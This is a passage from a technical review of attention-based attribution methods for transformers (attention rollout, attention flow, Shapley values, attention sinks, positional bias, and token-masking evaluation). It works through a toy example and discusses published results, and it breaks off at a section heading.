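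In this model, attention flow is an upper bound on the sensitivity. Rollout in effect starts with one unit at the readout position and divides it among the edges in proportion to their weights. No node holds more than one unit, so no edge carries more than its weight. The part that ends at token $i$ is therefore a permissible flow of size $R_i$, and the maximum flow is at least $R_i$. The flow scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 are each higher than the corresponding rollout score. But an upper bound need not preserve the order of the sensitivities, and here flow gives the same score to two tokens with different sensitivities.

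An undamped stationary score would equal the exact sensitivity in a model with infinitely many layers that all use the same attention matrix, but no trained transformer has this structure.

Some recent work on rollout states the restriction. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) treats rollout as a simplification of the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only to describe the product of matrices, not how the model's internal vectors change.

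### Vectors, signs and heads

Write $f^h(x_j)$ for the vector at position $j$ once head $h$ has multiplied it by its value and output matrices. At one layer, position $j$ adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_h a_{ij}^h\, f^h(x_j)$$

Averaging the weights over heads loses nothing if each of the $H$ heads only multiplies vectors by $1/H$. Otherwise the average can be misleading. Suppose one head puts all its attention on token 1 and multiplies its vector by 10, while another puts all its attention on token 2 and multiplies its vector by 0.1. Both tokens have an average weight of 0.5, but if their vectors start out equal, token 1 contributes 100 times as much as token 2.

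Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by the attention weight $a_{ij}$ alone. They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages with BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths $\|f(x_j)\|$ averaged 22% of their mean. For some tokens these lengths depended on the weights, which makes the correction larger than the modest one that independent variation would give. BERT puts a separator token, SEP, at the end of each passage, and many heads give it a lot of attention. The rank correlation between SEP's weight and $\|f(x_j)\|$ was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. Heads gave SEP large weights mostly when its vector $f(x_j)$ was short, so it contributed little. This would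 explain an earlier finding that BERT's predictions hardly change when the attention to SEP does.

Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore draws less from common words, but a graph of attention weights doesn't show this.

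*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) tested a similar correction on a model that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. It multiplied each token's weight by the factor by which a value projection stretches the token's vector. Median skin coverage, which reflects how much the scores fall on skin, rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and coverage rose in all 141 clips. The pulse signal is in the skin, so the corrected scores look more plausible, but coverage doesn't measure whether they better predict the effect of hiding part of the face.

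The length of a contribution vector still doesn't determine its effect, because its direction also matters. If a prediction depends only on the second coordinate of the final vector, a contribution of (3, 0) doesn't change the prediction, but the shorter contribution (0, 1) does.

Contributions can also cancel. Suppose two heads put all their attention on the same token, and one adds 1 to the output while the other subtracts 1. The token's averaged attention weight is 1, the maximum, but its net effect is zero. Adding the heads' vectors before measuring the length accounts for this cancellation, but not for cancellation between paths, where information from one token travels through two positions and arrives with opposite signs several layers later. Attention weights and lengths are never negative, so if a score multiplies them along each path and adds up the products, an extra path can never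 lower it.

### The residual share

Abnar and Zuidema gave the residual connection and the attention block equal shares. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual shares. They split the vector that leaves an attention block into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the position itself, and defined the mixing ratio as

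$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other positions}\|}{\|\text{part from other positions}\| + \|\text{part from position } i\|}$$

Under rollout's equal split, the average ratio would be 49% in BERT and 48% in RoBERTa, a model with a similar design. The measured averages were 19% and 16%. The vectors carried by the residual connection are much longer than those attention adds to them, and normalisation reduces attention's share slightly further.

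In the three-token example, if the residual connection gets 80% of the weight, the mixing ratio at the readout position is 16%, the same as RoBERTa's average. The rollout scores change from (0.34, 0.30, 0.36) to (0.13, 0.17, 0.71), so token 2 now ranks above token 1. In the averaging model, the effects of setting each token to zero become 0, 0.34 and 0.35, so token 3 now has a slightly larger effect than token 2.

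However, replacing 50% with 80% everywhere would not fix rollout, because the mixing ratio ranged from 1% to 61% across BERT's tokens and layers. It was also higher in smaller models, averaging 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest.

The share depends on how one measures it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each of BERT's internal vectors. After the first layer, a position's own token accounted for a median of only 30.6%, which seems to conflict with a mixing ratio of 19%, but the two methods combine contributions differently. Brunner and colleagues measured the length of each token's gradient and then added the lengths, so dozens of small contributions count in full. Kobayashi and colleagues added the vectors from other positions before measuring the length of the total,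 so contributions in opposite directions cancel. The gradients also cover the feed-forward block and changes in the attention weights.

### Feed-forward blocks and normalisation

A feed-forward block cannot move information between positions, but its input vector already mixes information from different tokens, and the block can change their proportions. For example, a unit might pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If token A contributes 3 to its input and token B contributes −2, the input is 1 and the output is 1. Removing A makes the input −2 and lowers the output to 0, so A's effect is 1. Removing B raises the output to 3, so B's effect is −2. These effects sum to −1, although the output is 1. When effects don't sum to the output, no set of fixed path weights can reproduce them all.

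Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended their method to these blocks with integrated gradients in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. This technique averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by each token's contribution. For the unit above, it assigns 3 to A and −2 to B. These scores add up to the output, as the method guarantees, but removing A lowers the output by 1, not 3, so scores that sum exactly to the output can still differ from the effect of removing a token.

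In the same paper, Kobayashi and colleagues mapped the contributions between positions before and after each component and calculated the rank correlation between the two maps. Averaged over layers, the correlation for the feed-forward network was 0.79 in BERT and 0.85 in GPT-2. For normalisation it was 0.73 and 0.62, so normalisation changed the maps more. Feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a layer's parameters, but they change the maps less than their size would suggest, partly because the residual connection and normalisation around them undo some of their changes. All of these maps consist of vector lengths, though, and a component that changes a map only slightly can still have a large effect on a prediction.

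Normalisation, the component with the larger influence, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, before a learned rescaling. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper that the result can be split exactly among the tokens if one uses the standard deviation of the complete vector. But removing a token changes that standard deviation. Suppose token A contributes (3, −3) and token B contributes (1, −1). Their sum is (4, −4), which normalises to (1, −1), and the exact split assigns three quarters of this to A and one quarter to B. Yet removing either token has no effect, because the remaining vector is divided by its own, smaller standard deviation and also normalises to (1, −1).

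An image model provides evidence that the missing parts matter in practice. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, calculated rollout for the 24 layers of DINOv2-L and measured how much the rows of the product differed using Dobrushin's coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if two positions draw on completely different input tokens and 0 if all positions draw on the input in the same proportions. For rollout averaged over 512 images, it was 0.0022. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, but even for single images it was at most 0.065 on average. If rollout described the model, all patches of an image would end up with almost the same vector, but DINOv2's patch vectors differ enough for tasks such as labelling every pixel or estimating its depth. Rola concludes that the differences must come from what rollout leaves out: the value matrices,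 the feed-forward blocks, normalisation and the true residual weights.

### Attention weights that change with the tokens

The derivation of rollout also assumed that the weights stay fixed. In a transformer they depend on the tokens. Consider one head whose output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. If an experimenter deletes token $i$ and leaves the other match scores as they were, softmax shares out the deleted token's weight among the others in proportion to their own weights. The output changes by

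$$o' - o = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

The effect of deleting a token therefore depends on how much its value differs from the head's output. Setting the value to zero with fixed weights instead changes the output by $-a_i v_i$. Suppose a head has weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the values 0, 2 and 0.5, so its output is 0.9. Setting each value to zero in turn, with fixed weights, changes the output by 0, −0.8 and −0.1. Deleting each token in turn, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, changes it by +0.6, −0.73 and +0.1. Token 1 adds nothing to the output, but it reduces the weights on the other two tokens, so deleting it raises the output by two-thirds. Deleting a token with a large weight has no effect if its value equals the head's output.

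Replacing one word with another also changes the match scores in the first layer, because the new word has a different key. In later layers, the new word changes the queries and keys of every position that has read from it.

A method that follows these changes does not always predict the effect of removing tokens better than one that ignores them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The first treats attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. The second also passes it through the weights and the softmax. On short film-review sentences, the first had an average correlation of 0.52 with the effects of masking single tokens in BERT, and the second had 0.22. On long film reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The paper suggests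 that part of the problem is that the second version approximates softmax by a straight line, which works for small changes but not for the removal of a whole token.

Rollout's correlations in the same tests were 0.08 and 0.04. Holding the weights fixed can't fully explain these low figures, since the best method also held the weights fixed. Unlike rollout, that method accounts for the value vectors and feed-forward blocks and starts from the model's actual output.

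### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that a head's output may not determine its attention weights. They call weights identifiable if the output allows only one set of them. Put the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ in the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $AT$. In BERT, each head compresses the vectors to 64 dimensions, so $T$ has a rank of at most 64. With more than 64 tokens, some rows of $T$ are combinations of others. There are then non-zero matrices $\tilde A$ with $\tilde A T = 0$, and

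$$(A + \tilde A)\,T = AT$$

The new weights must also sum to one, which removes one more dimension. They must be positive too, but any small enough change keeps them positive because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. For a text of 128 tokens, each row of weights can therefore move in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output or anything after it.

The head with values 0, 2 and 0.5 is a small example of this, because its values have only one dimension. Attention weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.55, 0.45, 0) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) all give an output of 0.9, so the output can be the same whether token 3 gets no attention or more than any other token.

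As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that $T$ turns into zero. In BERT, it matches ordinary attention exactly for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. The high attention to SEP in BERT's middle layers disappears under effective attention, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found. Abnar and Zuidema suggested building the attention graph from effective attention. But effective attention can be negative, and a negative number can't be the capacity of a pipe or the probability of a step.

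*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the argument overlooks whether the head could produce the alternative weights. A head calculates its match scores from queries and keys with 64 dimensions, so the matrix of scores, like $T$, has a rank of at most 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set required a matrix of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection in the 2019 dispute, that one can't change attention weights independently of the component that produces them. The test doesn't prove that the weights are unique, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider them too ambiguous to interpret.

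The non-identifiability of attention weights matters less for the question of reliance than it first seems to, because an experiment on a model tests the weights that the model actually has. Weights of (0.55, 0.45, 0) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) give the same original output, but setting token 3 to zero has no effect with the first set and lowers the output by 0.3 with the second.

### Attention flow and Shapley values

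Rollout has an exact causal meaning in one kind of model. For attention flow, the main theoretical claim is of another sort and comes from game theory. A Shapley value is a fair share of a joint result. The "players" might be the tokens of a text, and a payoff function $v(S)$ gives the result when only the players in the set $S$ take part. Add the players one by one in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that its arrival adds to the payoff:

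$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all orders $R$, and $P_i(R)$ is the set of players that come before $i$. This is the only way to divide the payoff that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total payoff. A player that never changes the payoff gets nothing. Two players that always make the same difference get the same share. If two payoff functions are added together, each player's shares are added too.

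For "dull plot, dull acting", the payoff is 1 if the verdict stays negative and 0 otherwise. Whichever "dull" is added first raises the payoff by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of one half, whereas removing one word at a time gives both a score of zero.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out to prove that attention flow has these properties when all the players come from the same layer. They run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph and record how much flow passes through each player. The payoff of a set is the total recorded flow through its members. Players in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one doesn't change the recorded flow through the others. Each player therefore adds its own flow to every set it joins, so its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds,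 equals that flow.

Metzger and colleagues showed that the step about blocking fails if a set's payoff is the maximum flow it can carry. Suppose a node reads from two tokens with weights of 0.5 each, and the only edge to that node from the layer above has a weight of 0.5. Either token alone can carry a flow of 0.5, but both together can carry no more than that because they share the edge. What one token adds depends on whether the other is already in the set. The algorithm may send all the flow through the first token and none through the second, although the two are interchangeable. Under this payoff, their Shapley values would be 0.25 each.

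Basing the payoff on one recorded flow avoids the competition, but the scores then depend on which maximum flow the algorithm finds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raised this objection and added a penalty that selects one flow. In Metzger and colleagues' example, the penalty would divide the flow equally. When the readout position is the only source, rollout also produces a maximum flow, because the one unit it divides among the paths is everything that can leave the source. By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's reasoning, rollout scores would then be Shapley values too, although they say in the same paper that rollout scores can't be.

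Metzger and colleagues' own fix is to define the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' separately calculated maximum flows. In their example, each token then has a value of 0.5. They call the correspondence with Shapley values trivial, and I agree, because it holds for any list of numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$. If the payoff of a set is the sum of its members' numbers, player $i$ adds $c_i$ whatever the order, so its Shapley value is $c_i$. The same proof also works for the column sums of an attention matrix or for random numbers.

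The same observation limits another of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's results, that the effects of removing one token at a time can almost never be Shapley values. They can be whenever the tokens' contributions are additive. In the averaging model, with the output as the payoff and absent tokens set to zero, the removal effects of 0, 0.60 and 0.18 are also the Shapley values.

The table gives the Shapley values in the three-token example for four payoff functions. For the third function, we calculate the maximum flow for every set of tokens. For example, tokens 2 and 3 together can carry a flow of 0.8, and all three tokens can carry 1.

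| Payoff of a set of tokens | Tokens 1, 2, 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate maximum flows | 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 | 3, then 1 and 2 tie |
| Sum of shares in the flow that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's penalty selects | 0.34, 0.29, 0.37 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Largest flow the set can carry | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Output of the averaging model, other tokens at zero | 0, 0.60, 0.18 | 2, 3, 1 |

Every row satisfies all four conditions for its own payoff. Only the last row's payoff measures the model's output, and that row's ranking differs from the others. The conditions guarantee a fair division of whatever the payoff measures, which for attention flow is flow through the graph.

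The payoff doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. With a single readout position, it also can't reflect the model's confidence, although they suggest that it does. The weights that leave that position always sum to one, and all of that weight can reach the input, so the total flow is 1 for every text. The condition about players that change nothing also doesn't carry over to the model. Token 1 has a positive value in each of the first three rows, but setting it to zero doesn't change the averaging model's output, because the token already holds the number zero.

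## Position, attention sinks and depth

A token can get a high centrality score because of its position in the text, regardless of which word is there. In most language models, a token can't attend to later positions, so tokens near the start can receive attention from more of the text. These models also learn to put spare attention on a token that carries little content, called an attention sink. When a score is computed by multiplying attention across layers, it depends less on which position makes the prediction as more layers are included.

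### Why walks on masked attention end at token 1

Rollout without the identity matrix is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the readout position in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each step, the probability of moving to a position is the attention weight on it. A token's score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

With a causal mask, which hides later positions, the walker can only stay put or move towards the start of the text. As in undamped TokenRank, it can't leave token 1 once it gets there. Softmax weights are never zero, so the walker always has some chance of jumping straight to token 1. If that chance is at least $\epsilon$ at every position, the chance of still being elsewhere after $t$ layers is at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$, which shrinks towards zero.

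Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the walk ends at token 1 in attention-only models whose trained matrices stay within fixed bounds. The text affects how fast the walk gets there, but not where it ends. If each position can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the walk still ends at token 1, though it may take several steps. If every position can see all of the first $K$ tokens, the walk ends somewhere among those $K$.

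Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how fast this happens when attention has no preferences at all, so that position $i$ puts a weight of $1/i$ on each token it can see. In a long text, each step then multiplies the walker's position by a random fraction between 0 and 1. After $H$ layers, the density of the score at relative position $x$ (0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end) is

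$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the score is spread evenly across the text, so the first tenth gets 10% of the total. That share rises to 60% with three layers and 97% with six, although no head gives any token more weight than another.

Residual connections slow this drift because they make the walker stay at its position more often. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved that the outcome in an infinitely deep model depends on the sum of $\lambda_t$, attention's share of each layer. Later tokens keep part of the score if the sum is finite, but token 1 still ends up with all of it if the sum is infinite, as it is with rollout's constant share of one half. In a model of ordinary depth, the mask favours early tokens and the residual connection favours the readout position's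 own token, so scores are often high at both ends of the text and low in the middle.

Some models also reduce match scores in proportion to distance, which favours recent tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that depth counteracts this preference too. If the penalty halves a token's weight with each step back, the token with the highest cumulative score is about as many steps back as the model has layers.

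The models' actual sensitivity also depends on position, so these biases aren't only errors in the scores. Chowdhury measured how strongly the final vector responded to each input vector in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model. The response was highest at the two ends of the text, and its rank correlation with the formula for uniform attention was 0.99. The trained model kept this shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, with the answer equally likely to be anywhere. Deeper networks favoured items near the start more strongly.

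A score can therefore match the effects of interventions partly by getting the positions right. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with measured token influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one profile must move, and how far, to match the other. The average distance was 0.09 when they estimated attention's share separately for each layer, and 0.62 for attention alone. Rollout with an equal split did about as badly as attention alone. In models with rotary position encoding, their version also uses the value and output matrices, so it isn't a pure attention score. Because the profiles are averages over many texts, a score could match them perfectly and still fail to identify the words that mattered in any one text.

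### Early bias or late bias

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a model without a mask, and warned that in a masked model both would be biased towards the first tokens. Azarkhalili and colleagues make the opposite prediction for PageRank, that later tokens will accumulate too much importance. The two predictions assume opposite directions of travel. Abnar and Zuidema follow edges from each position to the positions it reads from, and that walk ends at token 1. Azarkhalili and colleagues describe information moving forward from early tokens to late ones, and a walk in that direction ends at the last token, which no later position can read. (The graph their algorithm builds is two-way, so neither prediction describes it.)

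In the three-token example, the undamped TokenRank of $W_2$ was (1, 0, 0) for incoming attention and (0, 0, 1) for outgoing attention. The incoming result follows from the mask alone. Li (2026) points out in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* that every causal attention matrix has the same long-run distribution, whether its weights are trained or random. The exception is a matrix in which some later token attends only to itself. Otherwise, an undamped stationary score on a masked head contains no information about the text.

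### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema recommended normalising scores by what each position can attend to, but gave no formula. Metzger and colleagues proposed that attention flow should satisfy a condition they call positional independence, which requires every token to score $c$ when every edge has capacity $c$. With a readout position $r$ and at least two layers, the maximum flow from token $m$ in such a graph is $(r-m+1)\,c$, because an earlier token has more separate routes to the readout position. Dividing by $r-m+1$ would therefore satisfy the condition. The divisor in their paper is $1+(O-(n-m))-m$, where $O$ is the number of tokens and $n$ is the token being predicted. The two $m$'s cancel, leaving $O-n+1$, which is the same for every input token and so can't change their ranking.

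Another possible correction is to divide each score by the one that uniform attention would give. The table does this for the three-token example.

| Score | Example | Uniform attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout without identity | 0.76, 0.20, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 1.24, 0.72, 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.34, 0.30, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 1.06, 1.27, 0.81 |
| Attention flow | 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.50, 0.90 |

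Rollout ranked the tokens 3, 1, 2, which is the same order uniform attention produces, so the ranking is no evidence that the model preferred any of the three words. After the division, token 2 moves from last to first. Dividing the flow scores by $r-m+1$ instead gives (0.17, 0.25, 0.60), which leaves token 3 first, so the choice of correction matters as much as the choice of score.

Correcting for position also changes what the score measures. A ratio above 1 means that a token gets more attention than its position alone would predict. But the model may actually be more sensitive to the two ends of the text, in which case the corrected score could predict the effect of removing a token less well than the original score.

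### Why models form attention sinks

Trained models are also biased toward a few tokens, often only the first, which receive a large share of the attention although they carry little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines attention sinks by this mismatch between attention and content. Many models start every text with a special "beginning of sequence" token, or BOS, which usually becomes the sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to BOS in the large language model Llama 3.1 405B. The share of heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on BOS rose with model size, from 46% in the 8B version to 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

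Sinks form partly because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. One explanation for why the first token becomes the sink is that it is the only token every position can attend to. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested this by training a GPT-2 model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another. The fifth token became dominant instead of the first.

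Attending to a sink lets a head do almost nothing. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it high match scores, but its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. As with SEP in BERT, a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. Among the value vectors they plotted for this head, BOS had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest.

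They argue that this keeps deep models from mixing their tokens too much. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's vectors without BOS than with it. Longer texts involve more mixing, and in small models they trained, sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones.

A short value vector can still have an effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that shrinking the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-8B made the model's predictions steadily worse. This should have made little difference if the sink were only a place to put unused attention. The first token's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so it seems to cancel weak contributions from them. The purpose of sinks is still disputed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually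 Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also mentions a proposal that models use them to store information for later.

### Removing a sink

Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters. When BOS always came first in training, removing it afterwards reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so that probability became about 130 times smaller on average. Another model, trained without BOS in a fixed place, had a loss of 2.70 on text with no BOS and formed a sink on whatever token came first. A model can therefore predict well without BOS, but not if it has learned to rely on it in training.

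The same thing happens when a model processes a long text and keeps only the most recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by orders of magnitude once the model dropped the first few tokens. Keeping four of them prevented the increase.

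Not every sink is essential. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which blocking the largest sinks did little harm to models that fill in masked words over several rounds. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can depend on BOS as a whole without needing every head that attends to it.

Whether a high score for BOS is correct depends on what reliance means. These models don't work normally without BOS, so the measured reliance on it is very large if the experimenter deletes it. But BOS is the same token in every text, and under a causal mask it can read only itself, so its vector at every layer is also the same in every text. Replacing that vector with the one from a run on another text therefore has no effect, and the measured reliance is exactly zero. A score that ranks BOS first may be right about what the model needs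 in order to work, but it doesn't help explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

People who want the second kind of explanation usually correct for sinks manually. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) sets the weights of the first few tokens to the average and rescales the others. Some masking tests exclude special tokens such as CLS. Ignoring only the first token isn't always enough, because sinks can also form later in the text, as *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents.

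Whether we remove the sink before or after calculating rollout can also change how the remaining tokens rank. If token 1 is the sink in the three-token example and we ignore its score after calculating rollout, token 3 leads token 2 by 0.36 to 0.30. If we instead delete token 1 from both attention matrices and rescale the rows before calculating rollout, token 2 leads by 0.58 to 0.42.

Changing the model is another option. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports giving each head an extra trained score that competes with the real tokens for attention. This score absorbed much of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

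### Depth makes the rows alike

Each row of the rollout matrix is a weighted average of rows from the layers below, and averaging makes rows more alike. In the example, Dobrushin's coefficient, which falls to 0 when all rows are identical, is 0.9 for $A_1$ and 0.8 for $A_2$, but 0.66 for their product.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* proves that when the coefficient is small, every row of the matrix is close to the average row, which is the column sums divided by the number of tokens. Rollout then gives nearly the same scores for every readout position. The paper's models predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token per variable and no mask. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy stayed about the same.

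Most of this decline comes from how rollout is calculated. If a layer's attention matrix has identical rows, mixing it equally with the identity matrix gives a coefficient of one half, so $L$ such layers give $2^{-L}$. For 3, 11 and 20 layers, this predicts 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095, and the measured values are only 1.4 to 1.6 times higher. With a residual share of 80%, the same calculation for 20 layers would give 0.012. Rola found a coefficient of 0.0022 in the 24 layers of DINOv2-L, which is far above $2^{-24}$, so the rows of that model's attention matrices must differ more.

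The shared row still depends on training. It was close to uniform in untrained models and about eight times further from uniform in trained ones. These models average all their final vectors to make a prediction, so the average row is the right one to use. But in a classifier that reads only CLS, a very small coefficient would mean that rollout for CLS describes the attention matrices in general and hardly anything specific to CLS.

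In a masked model, the shared row is (1, 0, 0, …), so depth and masking both push the scores toward the start of the sequence. A sink makes the rows converge faster. If every position puts 0.9 of its attention on BOS, any two rows overlap by at least 0.9, and the coefficient is at most 0.1. But BOS has a short value vector, so each position mostly keeps the vector it had, even though the graph appears to show heavy mixing. A strong sink can therefore make the rows of the graph more alike while keeping the model's vectors more distinct.

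### What eigenvalues miss

Li measured how far the product of trained language models' attention matrices is from its limit, using texts of 128 tokens. The distance is $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.3, before the first layer. With attention alone, it was 0.0005 after GPT-2's 12 layers and about $10^{-21}$ after Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. With rollout's residual connections, it was 0.41 in GPT-2, so rollout scores at that depth still differ between readout positions.

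Researchers often use eigenvalues to estimate how quickly such differences fade. The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are its diagonal entries, which are the tokens' attention weights on themselves. If every token after the first attends only to the one before it, the eigenvalues are 1 for the first token and zero for the rest. This suggests that all differences disappear after one step, but each step only shifts the tokens along by one place, so in a text of ten tokens the differences last until the ninth step. Matrices that behave like this are called non-normal.

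For the attention-only products, the eigenvalue estimate of the remaining differences was too low by a factor of about 7 million in Pythia-410m, 29 million in GPT-2 and 130 billion in Llama-3-8B. When Li shuffled the weights within each row of GPT-2's matrices, the estimate was off by a factor of only 4.8, so most of the error in GPT-2 comes from patterns the model learned. These errors are a reason to be cautious about weighting heads by the second-largest eigenvalue, as Erel and colleagues do for TokenRank, although they work mainly with images.

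Li also used the Kreiss constant, which is near 1 when differences fade without delay and higher when they can persist or grow first. Heads with strong sinks had values near 1. To test whether sinks cause this, Li took three entries in Llama-3-8B's vectors that are thousands of times larger than usual at BOS and held them at zero or at their median throughout the model. Average attention to BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049 and the Kreiss constant rose from 1.41 to 7.44, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed.

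The loss also rose sharply, but the missing sink may not be the reason, because the same intervention sharply raised the losses of GPT-2 and Pythia while leaving their sinks in place. Holding random entries fixed had almost no effect in any of the models. The experiment used only eight texts, and it changed the vectors at every layer, so it can't show whether the higher loss came from the missing sink or from other damage.

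Finally, Li tested whether properties of a head's attention matrix predict how much ablating the head harms the model. The predictors included eigenvalues, attention to BOS, how evenly the head spreads its attention, and the Kreiss constant. They explained practically none of the variation in harm in any of the three models, and they did worse than chance at picking out the five most important heads. These properties describe one head at a time, but Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to the others.

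## Tests that remove tokens

Most tests of rollout, flow and PageRank scores remove tokens rather than whole heads. Researchers rank the tokens in a text or image, remove some of them and measure how much the prediction worsens. If the ranking reflects what the model relies on, removing the top few tokens should worsen the prediction much more than removing the same number at random.

### How the tests work

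Abnar and Zuidema used a simple test they call blank-out. They replaced one token at a time with UNK, a placeholder for unknown words, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each attention-based score.

Blank-out misses redundant words, such as the two "dull"s in "dull plot, dull acting". Hiding tokens cumulatively, starting from the top of the ranking, avoids this problem because the verdict changes once both words are gone. A common measure for cumulative tests is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For $N$ texts, Azarkhalili and colleagues define it as

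$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p(\hat y\,|\,x_i) - p(\hat y\,|\,\tilde x_i^{\,k})\Big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the model predicts for the complete text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{\,k}$ is the same text with the top $k$% of its tokens masked. They calculate it for $k = 10, 20, \dots, 90$ and average the nine values. An average of 0.4 means that masking lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.4, for example from 0.95 to 0.55. Higher values are better.

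For images, researchers often plot the model's accuracy, or the probability of the predicted class, against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). This is the average accuracy or probability across masking levels, so lower values are better.

In the averaging model from the three-token example, setting token 1, 2 or 3 to zero on its own lowers the output by 0, 0.60 or 0.18 respectively. Rollout ranks the tokens 3, 1, 2. Removing token 3 lowers the output by 0.18, and also removing token 1 lowers it no further, so the average fall over the two steps is 0.18. PR-A ranks the tokens 1, 2, 3, which gives falls of 0 and 0.60, an average of 0.30. The best possible order gives 0.69. Comparison with a random order, which gives 0.39 on average, shows that both graph scores do worse than chance here.

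AOPC also depends on the direction of an effect. If a negative review calls the photography beautiful, masking "beautiful" makes the model more confident that the review is negative. The model relies on the word, since its output changes, but ranking the word first lowers a score's AOPC. A score based on attention alone can't avoid this, but one that keeps only positive gradients might.

### The 2020 correlations

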